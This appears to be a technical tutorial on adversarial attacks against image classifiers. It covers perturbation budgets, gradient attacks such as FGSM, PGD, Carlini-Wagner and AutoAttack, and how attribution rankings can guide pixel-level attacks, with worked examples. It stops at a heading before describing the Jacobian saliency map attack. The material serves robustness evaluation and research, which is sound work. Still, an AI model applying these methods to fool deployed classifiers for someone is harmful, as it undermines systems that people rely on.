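# Using attribution rankings of input features to find adversarial examples for image classifiers

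## Adversarial examples, perturbation budgets and attribution rankings

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values, scores each class on a fixed list, and picks the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is a picture changed, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The change can be very small. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) fooled a network trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes, by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Adversarial examples are useful to attackers and also to people who build classifiers, who usually test robustness by searching for adversarial examples and counting how often the search succeeds.

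Attribution methods come from a separate line of research and give each pixel a score for how much it matters to the classifier's output. People mostly use these scores to check whether a classifier relies on sensible parts of the picture, but ranking pixels by score can also suggest which ones to attack first. How useful the ranking is for this depends on what the scores measure and what limits are placed on the attacker, so both need definitions.

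### Four ways to limit the change

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, formally define an adversarial example. Suppose a classifier correctly puts an image x in class c. An image z is an adversarial example at x if the classifier's highest score at z belongs to a class other than c, the distance from x to z is at most ε under a chosen distance measure, and z is a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The margin, defined as the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, is a convenient measure of an attack's progress. The attack has succeeded when the margin is negative. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, which is harder.

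The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and it means nothing until one fixes the distance. Nearly all the work on images uses a p-norm of the change δ = z − x:

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Setting p = 1 gives the total change (ℓ1), and p = 2 gives the Euclidean length (ℓ2). The two limiting cases are the ℓ0 budget, which counts the entries that differ, and the ℓ∞ budget, which measures only the largest single change.

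Our running example is a 32×32 colour image, the size used in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes. The image has 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. The table gives measurements for two changes to it. The first shifts every number by 8/255, about three per cent of the full range, and the second turns a single black pixel white.

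| Budget | Every number shifted by 8/255 | One pixel from black to white |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1,024 pixels (3,072 numbers) | 1 pixel (3 numbers) |
| ℓ1 | 96.4 | 3 |
| ℓ2 | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 1 |

The two changes have almost the same Euclidean length but are nearly opposite by every other measure. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which norm is best because, they argue, none matches human perception perfectly.

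The ℓ0 row is easy to misread because papers count changes differently. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs, while some other work counts each colour value separately. A budget of 30 therefore allows all three values to change in 30 pixels under the first convention, but in only 10 under the second. This difference comes up often because papers that use rankings mostly work with ℓ0 budgets.

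### Attacks that follow the gradient

An attacker's options also depend on access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients through it, while a black-box attacker can only send in images and read the outputs. Carlini and Wagner assume white-box access and call the assumption conservative but realistic, because a black-box attacker can train a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting images against the real target.

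White-box attacks usually start from a loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the classifier does worse on image x with correct label y. The common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for each input number, how fast the loss rises as that number goes up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, treated the loss as a straight-line function of the input and asked which change raises it most under an ℓ∞ budget. The answer is to spend the whole budget on every number, each in its helpful direction:

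z = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Their explanation is that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, such a change moves the output by ε·m·n. The budget ε stays fixed as n grows, so thousands of tiny changes add up to a large effect. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger network to 89.4%.

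A neural network is not really linear, and a single large step can overshoot. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) repeats what is by now the standard verdict, that FGSM underestimates how vulnerable a model is in the worst case. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

Here Π is the projection, which moves any number more than ε from its original value back to the limit. Attackers usually run PGD several times, each from a random point inside the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. The runs ended at points far apart, but with nearly the same loss and no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients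 alone would do much better. PGD became the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

Carlini and Wagner turned the problem around. Their ℓ2 attack has no preset budget and searches for the smallest change that works, by minimising

‖δ‖₂² + c · h(x + δ)

where h is the amount by which the best-scoring other class still beats the target class, and zero once the target wins. The constant c trades a short change against a successful one. The attack finds a suitable c by binary search and runs gradient descent for each value it tries. A change of variables keeps every pixel in the valid range along the way. The attack succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. What it delivers is a distance for each image, so reports on it give average distances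 next to success rates.

Mądry and colleagues' conjecture has held up well on some models and badly on others. Croce and Hein trace part of the problem to PGD's fixed step size and part to the cross-entropy loss. When a classifier gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to step in. They showed that on a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing all the class scores by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted class for any image, was enough to make the attack work.

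Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss based on the margin divided by a gap between scores, which doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest successful change. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search. AutoAttack succeeds on an image if any of the four attacks does. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic defended models. For all but one, they measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. Beating plain FGSM is therefore weak evidence that an explanation-guided attack is strong, and even beating PGD is weak evidence if PGD was run poorly.

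### Attribution methods

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of each input feature's contribution to the prediction, relative to a baseline input such as a black image. Other methods score each feature by sensitivity, which is how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly. Below, f(x) is the classifier's output for the class being explained, and aᵢ is the score of feature i.

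Gradient saliency is the plainest method, and goes back to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013):

aᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

Some authors square the derivative instead, which leaves the order of the features unchanged. Gradient times input multiplies the signed derivative by the feature's value:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the derivative along the straight line from a baseline b to the image and multiplies by the distance travelled:

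aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero however strongly the classifier would react to brightening it, so an attacker who chooses pixels by score could overlook it. Gradient times input also gives black pixels a score of zero.

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output score. Each neuron divides its share of the score among the neurons that fed it, layer by layer down to the pixels, so that the total stays the same. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) derived rules of this kind in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. Deep Taylor decomposition approximates each neuron's relevance by a first-order Taylor expansion around a nearby point where that relevance is zero, and uses the terms of the expansion as the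 shares. Preserving the total does not guarantee a sensible ranking. Montavon and colleagues point out that a method that put the entire score on the first pixel of every image would also preserve it.

LIME fits a simple, readable model g, for instance a linear one, to the classifier's behaviour near the image, and takes its scores from g. In the notation of Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, it picks the g that minimises

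Σ exp(−d(x, x′)) · (f(x′) − g(x′))²

plus a penalty for complexity. The sum runs over altered copies x′ of the image, and closer copies count for more.

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. If all features start at their baseline values and switch to their actual values one at a time, the score of feature i is the change in f when i switches, averaged over all possible orders. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes Shapley value estimation as the state of the art for attributions that add up to the output.

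Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. It takes the activation maps Aᵏ of a convolutional layer (grids that record where in the picture the network has detected something), weights each by the average derivative of f with respect to its entries, and keeps the positive part of the sum:

map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use Grad-CAM by default in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*. The grid of the convolutional layer it uses is usually much smaller than the image, so Grad-CAM ranks regions rather than single pixels.

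| Method | Access | Cost for one image |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency, gradient times input | Gradients | One backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 gradient calls |
| Deep Taylor, relevance propagation | Weights and activations | One forward and one backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients at an inner layer | One backward pass |
| LIME | Queries only | One query per altered copy |
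| SHAP, general form | Queries only | About 1,024 queries per order, if the features are the pixels of a 32×32 image |

SHAP also has faster variants that do look inside the network. One of them, DeepLIFT SHAP, propagates contributions back through the layers.

These methods disagree even on trivial functions. For f = min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, remark that preferring one result to the other seems somewhat subjective. That may be true for someone who wants to understand the model, but an attacker can settle the matter by experiment, because lowering x₁ slightly lowers the output and lowering x₂ slightly does not change it.

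Colour images also require a choice between ranking individual channel values and ranking whole pixels. The formulas above score all 3,072 values separately, while Montavon and colleagues sum the three channels to get one score per pixel. Summing is harmless when every score is positive, but when scores are signed, a pixel whose red and blue values have large scores of opposite sign can total near zero and fall far down the ranking.

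### From a ranking to an attack

A simple heuristic uses attribution to search for adversarial examples. It computes an attribution for the correct class on the image x and sorts the features from highest score to lowest. It then changes the features one at a time in that order, keeping the earlier changes and running the classifier after each one, until the label flips or the budget runs out. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image with its k top-ranked features changed, the attack returns the first x⁽ᵏ⁾ with a negative margin, and k is the ℓ0 size of the perturbation.

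A ranking supplies places and no values. The attacker still has to decide whether to brighten or darken a pixel and by how much, and may well use a gradient for that. Four other choices separate the published attacks, and papers often run them together:

- what the score measures;
- whether the attacker computes the ranking once, on the clean image (a fixed ranking), or again as the image changes (an updated ranking, as in the Jacobian saliency map attack);
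- whether the ranking confines the changes to the top features or merely steers a search that may go elsewhere;
- whether the attacker checks each change against the model before keeping it.

A similar procedure was used to test explanations before anyone proposed it as an attack. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a test from Samek and colleagues (2015) that randomly varies the intensities of the top k pixels by attribution and measures how far the classifier's score drops. A large drop is supposed to show that the attribution was good. Sundararajan and colleagues distrust the test because the altered images look unnatural, and the score may fall only because the network was not trained on anything like them. This doesn't matter for an attack, provided the image stays within the perturbation budget, but it makes a successful attack weak evidence that the ranking describes the model accurately.

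Related work also combines attributions with small changes to images, but it aims to change the explanation rather than the prediction. Baniecki and Biecek distinguish ordinary adversarial examples, which change x into x′ so that the prediction differs, from adversarial examples against explanations, which change the attribution while keeping the prediction about the same. The method in *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) is of the second kind, but is easy to mistake for the heuristic because it also selects features by rank. It takes a second image that the classifier assigns with high confidence to the original's runner-up class, finds that image's highest-scoring features, and blends them faintly into the original. On two ImageNet classifiers, this altered the explanations far more than random noise of the same strength did. Because the method tries to keep the label unchanged, its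 successes would count as failed attacks under the heuristic. Pesce and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the model's predictions and explanations but not its weights. If a service publishes a gradient-based attribution with each prediction, such an attacker can therefore get a feature ranking without computing any gradients.

The names invite another confusion. "Gradient-based" and "explanation-guided" sound like alternatives, but the plainest attribution is itself a gradient. Liu and colleagues work out the connection. If f is the probability of the correct class and L is cross-entropy, then L = −log f, and so

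∇ₓL = −∇ₓf / f

Because f is a single positive number for any one image, gradient saliency ranks the features in exactly the same order as the size of the loss gradient. The ranking uses only the sizes of the gradient's entries, while FGSM uses only their signs. The match is exact only when the attribution is computed on the probability. Many attributions are instead computed on the raw class score, before the conversion to probabilities. The loss gradient then also contains terms for the rival classes, so the two orders can differ. The failure that Croce and Hein documented also affects saliency rankings. When a classifier is so confident that the loss gradient rounds to zero, saliency computed on the probability is close to zero everywhere, and the ranking is mostly noise or ties.

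An attack is explanation-guided if attribution decides which features change, or in what order. FGSM under an ℓ∞ budget changes all of them, so it needs no order. An attack that sorts pixels by gradient size and alters the top 50 is both gradient-based and explanation-guided. Chen and colleagues' "explanation-guided adversarial training" trains a model to resist attacks, and the attack it uses is ordinary PGD, so it is not an explanation-guided attack in this sense.

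### Success rate and robust accuracy

Two numbers summarise how an attack does on a set of test images. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still gets right afterwards, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Each follows from the other once one knows the clean accuracy, the share right before any attack:

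robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate)

Croce and Hein report that the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues classifies 87.14% of test images correctly when they are clean and 44.04% after AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The attack's success rate is therefore 49.5% of the images the model originally classified correctly. Robust accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on a model's true robustness, because a stronger attack may lower it. For example, the cross-entropy attack in AutoAttack left the Atzmon defence with a robust accuracy of 79.67%, and the full ensemble left it with 40.22%.

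Robust accuracy and success rate are hard to interpret without the perturbation budget. Croce and Hein tested Grathwohl and colleagues' JEM-10 classifier with AutoAttack at two ℓ∞ budgets, and its robust accuracy was 9.92% at 8/255 and 47.97% at 4/255. Halving the budget therefore lowered AutoAttack's success rate from 89% to 47%. That difference is larger than most of the improvements that papers report for one attack over another.

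Comparing attacks across norms is worse, and comparisons between ranking attacks and gradient attacks very often do this. A ranking attack usually changes a few pixels by a lot. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change about 32 times as large as an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows, while PGD within that budget may change all 1,024 pixels and so exceed any tight ℓ0 limit. If both attacks have a success rate of 90%, that doesn't show which is stronger. A fair test runs both on the same model and images, with the same goal (targeted or untargeted). It either holds them to one budget in one norm or records the smallest change in that norm with which each succeeds.

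## When a ranking of pixels tells an attacker where to act

The heuristic of changing the highest-scoring pixels first rests on an argument with three premises:

1. The attribution picks out the features on which the present prediction depends.
2. Changing those features moves the output more than changing others would.
3. The perturbation budget has room for the change.

If all three hold, changing pixels in ranked order should flip the label quickly. A linear classifier is a good place to test them because its attributions are exact. The gradient is the same at every input, and gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give the same scores when they share a black baseline. If the heuristic still fails, the cause is a flaw in the argument rather than inaccurate attributions.

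### The best change under each budget

Suppose the margin is linear, m(x) = w·x + b. A change δ in the input then changes the margin by Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ, and the attacker wants this sum to be as negative as the budget allows. Any feature the attacker changes should decrease if its weight is positive and increase if its weight is negative. The attacker then only has to decide how to divide the budget among the features.

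Ignore for a moment that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) gives a single formula for the best division under an ℓp budget:

size of δᵢ ∝ (size of wᵢ)^(1/(p−1))

For ℓ∞ the exponent is 0, so every feature moves by the same amount and only the signs of the weights matter, as in FGSM. For ℓ2 the exponent is 1, so each feature moves in proportion to its weight. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit, and the whole budget goes to the feature with the largest weight in absolute value. If several features tie, any split among them works equally well, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) notes.

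A change of length ε in the p-norm can lower the margin by up to ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the smallest change that brings a margin m to zero has length m/‖w‖_q. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) derives the same quotient for neural networks, with the gradient of the margin in place of w, but for a network it is only an approximation.

The limits on pixel values complicate this, since a black pixel can't get any darker. A feature's room is how far it can move in its harmful direction, which is xᵢ if its weight is positive and 1 − xᵢ if its weight is negative. Under ℓ∞, each feature moves by ε or by its room, whichever is smaller, and the order still doesn't matter. The order does matter under ℓ1, where Croce and Hein (2021) proved in *Mind the Box* that the best step pushes the steepest feature to its limit, then the next steepest, and so on until the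 budget runs out. For images with random pixel values, they calculate that such a step changes more than 2ε features on average, which at the usual ℓ1 budget of 12 means more than 24 of the 3,072 features in a CIFAR-10 image. Their own attack starts by changing a fifth of all features and later changes fewer, because steps as sparse as the optimal one would make slow progress within the usual number of iterations.

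An ℓ0 budget limits only the number of features changed, so the attacker moves each chosen feature to its limit. In a linear model, this lowers the margin by the size of the feature's weight times the distance it moves, a product called the attainable gain. These effects add up, so the best k features to change are those with the k largest attainable gains. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) presents an attack that changes a few whole pixels. It scores each candidate pixel by summing the attainable gain over the three colour values.

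| Budget | Best change to a linear margin | Ranking needed |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Every feature moves by ε, or to its limit | None, only signs |
| ℓ2 | Features move in proportion to their weights, until they reach a limit | None, only signs and sizes |
| ℓ1 | The steepest features go to their limits, one after another | By size of weight |
| ℓ0 | k features go to their limits | By size of weight times room |

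A ranking is therefore most useful under ℓ0 and ℓ1 budgets. Under an ℓ∞ budget with no other restriction, using a ranking to select pixels can only weaken a linear attack, because leaving a pixel unchanged loses its contribution without allowing larger changes to other pixels. If all the weights had the same magnitude and no pixel reached the limit of its valid range, an attacker who changed only the top tenth of the pixels would need ten times the ε for the same effect.

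### Four pixels

The heuristic can fail even for a model whose input is only four grey pixels. The model's bias is 1.0, and its margin on the image below is 1.02.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight | 1.0 | −3.0 | 0.8 | −2.0 |
| Contribution (black baseline) | 1.0 | −1.5 | 0.72 | −0.2 |
| Room to move | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
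| Largest possible drop in margin | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.72 | 1.8 |

An attacker who ranks the pixels by contribution starts with pixel 1. Turning it black removes its whole contribution but leaves a margin of 0.02, so the classifier is still right. The attacker then turns pixel 3, the next in the ranking, black as well, and the label flips. Changing pixel 4 alone would have been enough. It has the smallest absolute contribution of the four, but turning it white lowers the margin by 1.8, to −0.78. Changing only pixel 2, which comes last in the signed ranking, also flips the label.

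Sorting by absolute contribution would put pixel 2 first, which is a good choice in this example, but the attacker would still have to know whether to raise or lower its value. Many tests of explanations "remove" important pixels by blacking them out, which here would raise the margin from 1.02 to 2.52.

The next table gives the smallest change that brings the margin to zero. Flipping the label takes slightly larger ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes. In the right-hand column, only pixels 1 and 3, the two with positive contributions, can change.

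| Budget | Any pixel may change | Only pixels 1 and 3 may change |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.15 | 0.567 |
| ℓ2 | 0.267 | 0.796 |
| ℓ1 | 0.34 | 1.025 |
| ℓ0 | 1 pixel | 2 pixels |

With the restriction, the attack needs a larger change under every budget. The factor is largest under ℓ∞, where the required change is nearly four times as big. All four contributions are exactly right, and the mistake is to infer that changing a pixel moves the output most because the prediction depends on that pixel.

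### Contribution, sensitivity and attainable gain

People call three different quantities in the example importance. Contribution ranks the pixels 1, 3, 4, 2. Sensitivity, here the size of the weight, ranks them 2, 4, 1, 3. Attainable gain, the largest possible drop in the margin, ranks them 4, 2, 1, 3.

For a pixel with a positive weight, contribution and attainable gain are equal, because the attacker does the most damage by turning the pixel black, which is also the baseline. The heuristic works perfectly on such pixels. For a pixel with a negative weight, the attainable gain is the size of the weight minus the size of the contribution. Among pixels with the same negative weight, the best to attack are therefore those with the smallest contributions in size. These pixels are dark, and brightening them would count against the correct class, but an explanation of the current prediction would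 not highlight them because they contribute little to it.

Changing the baseline can fix this. With a white baseline, the contributions become 0, 1.5, −0.08 and 1.8, so pixel 4 ranks first, though pixels 1 and 3 now look useless. If each pixel's baseline is instead the value an attacker would change it to (black for a positive weight, white for a negative one), every contribution equals the attainable gain. An attribution can therefore serve an ℓ0 attacker very well if the baseline is chosen with the attack in mind, but the usual black image was chosen to represent missing information.

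Some attribution methods start from sensitivity. In *Maximally Invariant Data Perturbation as Explanation*, Hara, Ikeno and colleagues (2018) reversed the definition of an adversarial example by asking how far each feature can move, while the others move too, without changing the predicted class. They use a linear programme on a first-order approximation of the classifier to find the largest box of changes that preserve the class, then give high scores to the features that can move least. With two classes, the best box gives full freedom first to the features with the smallest gradients and last to those with the largest, so the scores follow sensitivity. When they tested VGG16 on 200 animal photos, greying out the lowest-scoring half of the pixels seldom changed the classification. This is good evidence that the network could classify the photos with those pixels greyed out, but it doesn't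 test how quickly changes to the high-scoring pixels would flip the label.

Wang and colleagues treat the gap between attribution and sensitivity as a sign of weakness in the model, and propose measuring it by the cosine between the gradient and the absolute LIME scores. They read a low value as a warning that the model is most sensitive to features the explanation does not list as important. The idea is sensible, but the formula is flawed because it takes absolute values of the LIME scores and not of the gradient. If LIME recovered the weights of the four-pixel model perfectly, the cosine would be −0.78, although perfect agreement should give 1.

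A two-class example also hides the effect of rival classes, which an attribution computed on the correct class's score leaves out. A patch of fur may raise the scores of two dog breeds equally. It then gets a high attribution for the correct breed, but changing it doesn't change the margin between the two scores. An attacker can avoid this problem by computing the attribution on the margin, but then has to choose a rival class. Hara and colleagues had the opposite problem. In their method, a similar rival class could hide features that matter to both classes, so they loosened their constraints.

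### What a linear model hides

Neural networks are not linear, but both gradient explanations and gradient attacks begin by treating them as if they were. Liu and colleagues write the shared approximation as

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + g·(x − x₀)

where x₀ is the original image, f is the probability of the correct class and g its gradient at x₀. The large entries of g serve as the explanation. Moving the image in the direction −g is the ℓ2 attack, and keeping only the signs gives FGSM. A bad approximation therefore spoils the explanation and the attack together, and a ranking by gradient size won't rescue an attack that follows the gradient.

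Saturation provides the strongest argument for using contribution scores. Suppose the margin is min(1, 4x) − 0.5 for a single pixel x, currently at 0.9. The gradient is zero, so gradient saliency and gradient times input give the pixel a score of zero. But turning it black lowers the margin from 0.5 to −0.5. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the pixel a score of 1, which equals this drop. An attacker with an ℓ0 budget should therefore use the contribution score here rather than the sensitivity. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the contribution score doesn't help, because the margin doesn't change until the pixel falls below 0.25.

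Liu and colleagues draw an analogy between integrated gradients and iterative attacks, since both combine gradients from many points along a path, but the paths lie in different places. For a pixel at 0.9 with a black baseline, only about 3.5% of the integrated gradients path lies within 8/255 of the original value, while PGD gathers all its gradients within that budget. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and averaging over a small neighbourhood in this way is closer to what a small-budget attacker needs. Liu and colleagues suggest reversing such an averaged map to make an attack.

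**Interaction** between pixels means that the effect of changing one depends on the state of the others. Suppose the margin is max(x₁, x₂) − 0.5 and both pixels are white. Blackening either one alone leaves the margin unchanged, but blackening both flips the label. Shapley values give the two pixels equal credit, so an attacker who works down the ranking and keeps every change will succeed at the second pixel. An attacker who keeps only changes that lower the margin will reject both and fail. Checking each change usually protects against worse mistakes, but in this case it prevents success. Interaction can also make a ranking outdated, because each change can alter the effect of changing the remaining pixels. How much this matters on real networks has to be measured; *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found pairs of pixel changes to be close to additive.

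Curvature is the remaining difficulty, and it matters most for large changes to single pixels. According to *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018), the sign step is as good as the best possible ℓ∞ change up to an error of order ε². In an ℓ∞ attack ε² is tiny, while an ℓ0 attack can change a pixel by its full range. The contrast is less clear than these sizes suggest, because the constant in front of ε² may grow with the number of pixels.

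A rough calculation shows that the linear prediction is larger, relative to its possible error, for the ℓ∞ attack than for the one-pixel attack. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of Euclidean distance, the linear prediction for a change δ is off by at most λ‖δ‖₂²/2. The two changes to a CIFAR-10 image compared earlier, a shift of every number by 8/255 and one black pixel turned white, have nearly the same Euclidean length, so this bound is about the same for both. But if every entry of the gradient had the same size s, the predicted gain would be about 96s for the small shift and 3s for the single pixel, a ratio of about 32. A real attacker would pick a pixel with a much larger gradient than average, and the curvature along one pixel may be well below λ, so the true gap is probably smaller, though it still favours the ℓ∞ attack, which doesn't need a ranking.

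*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* makes this precise for single pixels. Let λᵢ bound how fast the gradient for pixel i changes as that pixel's three colour values change. The true effect of changing the pixel then differs from the linear prediction by at most 3λᵢ/2. Two consequences follow:

- Changing pixel i is certain to lower the margin only if its attainable gain exceeds 3λᵢ/2.
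- Pixel i is certain to be a better choice than pixel j only if its attainable gain is larger by more than 3(λᵢ + λⱼ)/2.

Ranking pixels in the right order is therefore harder than finding one that helps. A gradient ranking may put many useful pixels near the top but in the wrong order. We can't use the bound to work out how often that happens, because λᵢ is normally unknown, so the paper measures the gradient's reliability directly.

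### A theorem about explanations, and why scores do not inherit it

Other research defines explanations logically and proves a theorem linking them to adversarial examples. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) defines an explanation of a class as a set of feature values that guarantees the class, meaning that every possible input with those values belongs to it, and no smaller part of the set guarantees it. A counterexample is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a particular other class.

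The theorem is that every explanation conflicts with every counterexample, meaning that they give different values to at least one feature. If an explanation and a counterexample did not conflict, some input could contain both, and the classifier would have to put it in two classes at once. The complete list of counterexamples therefore determines the complete list of explanations, and vice versa. The members of each list are the minimal consistent sets that conflict with every member of the other. The closest adversarial example to a given input combines the feature values in the nearest counterexample with the input's own values for all other features.

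Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook problem, predicting whether a customer will wait for a restaurant table. In their model, two explanations guarantee that the customer waits. One requires some patrons in the restaurant and an estimated wait of no more than 60 minutes. The other requires a weekend, a price below the top category and a wait of no more than 60 minutes. A wait of more than 60 minutes conflicts with both explanations and is a counterexample by itself. For a customer who faces a ten-minute wait, changing only the wait to more than 60 minutes gives an adversarial example.

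They also tried the idea on neural networks that tell two handwritten digits apart. In one image of a 5, they let only 20 selected pixels vary, each either black or white. An exact solver found 20 explanations of one pixel each, and a single counterexample in which all 20 pixels were white. Any one black pixel was therefore enough to keep the label at 5, so an attacker who could change only these pixels had to make all 20 white. As in the max example with two inputs, no ranking of the pixels could have shortened the attack.

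Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, object that this theorem concerns explanations that hold across the entire input space, while people usually want to explain one prediction, and adversarial examples come with a distance limit. They build the limit into the definitions. For a given image and budget:

- an abductive explanation is a minimal set of features such that holding them fixed rules out every adversarial example within the budget;
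- a contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features such that changing only them allows one.

The same duality holds between these two kinds of explanation for any ℓp norm. Every successful attack must change at least one feature from each abductive explanation, and an attack can succeed by changing only the features in any one contrastive explanation. For ℓ0 budgets, *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) states that a contrastive explanation with k features guarantees an adversarial example that changes k features.

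The guarantee depends on the budget. Huang and Marques-Silva describe a classifier that takes three real numbers and outputs 1 when 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃. At the input (1, 1, 1), changing any one feature can flip the output if the size of the change is unlimited, but with an ℓ1 budget of 1, only changing x₁ can. An ordinary attribution method doesn't take the budget into account, so it would return the same ranking in both cases.

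Logical explanations also take a lot of computation. The checks in the 2019 algorithm are NP-hard, and the number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva wrote that existing exact methods could handle networks with a few tens of neurons. Their own algorithm replaces the logic solver with a tool that searches for adversarial examples. It starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time, calling the tool after each step and fixing the feature again if the tool finds an adversarial example. For a CIFAR-10 image, that could mean 3,072 calls. This is a reasonable way to compute an explanation, but it makes little sense as an attack, because if an adversarial example exists within the budget, at least one of the calls will find one before the explanation is complete.

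Attribution scores take much less computation, but even more accurate scores would not provide the theorem's guarantee. The theorem applies to sets of features and to every input that shares certain values, whereas a score applies to one feature and summarises the classifier's behaviour at a point, along a line or on average. A list of individual scores therefore cannot show that a label will hold until 20 pixels have all changed.

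Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) also make this point about Shapley values, in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. They call a feature irrelevant if it appears in no abductive explanation, and prove for discrete features that a minimal ℓ0 adversarial example never changes an irrelevant feature. They then give examples of classifiers in which irrelevant features get the largest Shapley values. Several of these examples are weak evidence about image classifiers, because the paper computes the Shapley values on class numbers, as if class 3 were three times class 1. In the first of these, whether the classifier predicts the class being explained depends only on x₁, so Shapley values computed on an indicator for that class (1 if predicted, 0 otherwise) would give x₁ all the credit.

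*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a cleaner example, a classifier with four binary inputs that outputs 1 only when x₁ = 0 and exactly one of the other three inputs is 1. At (0, 0, 0, 0) the output is 0, and changing x₂, x₃ or x₄ alone flips it. The Shapley values for this input, with the average taken over all possible inputs, are 0.172 for x₁ and −0.120 for each of the others. An attacker who ranks inputs by the absolute size of these values therefore changes x₁ first. Once x₁ is 1, the output is 0 whatever the other inputs are, so an attacker who keeps that change can never succeed.

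This attacker would have succeeded on the first change by using the signs of the scores. The scores explain the output 1, but the predicted class is 0. Scores for the predicted class have the opposite signs, so a signed ranking puts x₁ last. Marques-Silva and Huang reject the appeal to signs because x₁ can neither secure nor overturn the prediction. That seems fair as a criticism of explanations, but the sign matters a great deal for an attack.

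They also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary inputs. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one by absolute Shapley value for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. Counted per input, the figure is about 10%, or about 1% if the two scores must also have the same sign. Even exact Shapley values therefore misrank features in some cases, and an attacker who sees only the scores cannot tell which.

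## Rankings recomputed after every change: the Jacobian saliency map attack and its successors

A ranking computed on the clean image can go out of date as the image changes. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) therefore computes a new ranking after every change. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* as a targeted attack for ℓ0 budgets. Most later attacks of this kind are either modified versions that fix problems with JSMA or alternatives to it.

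### The attack step by step

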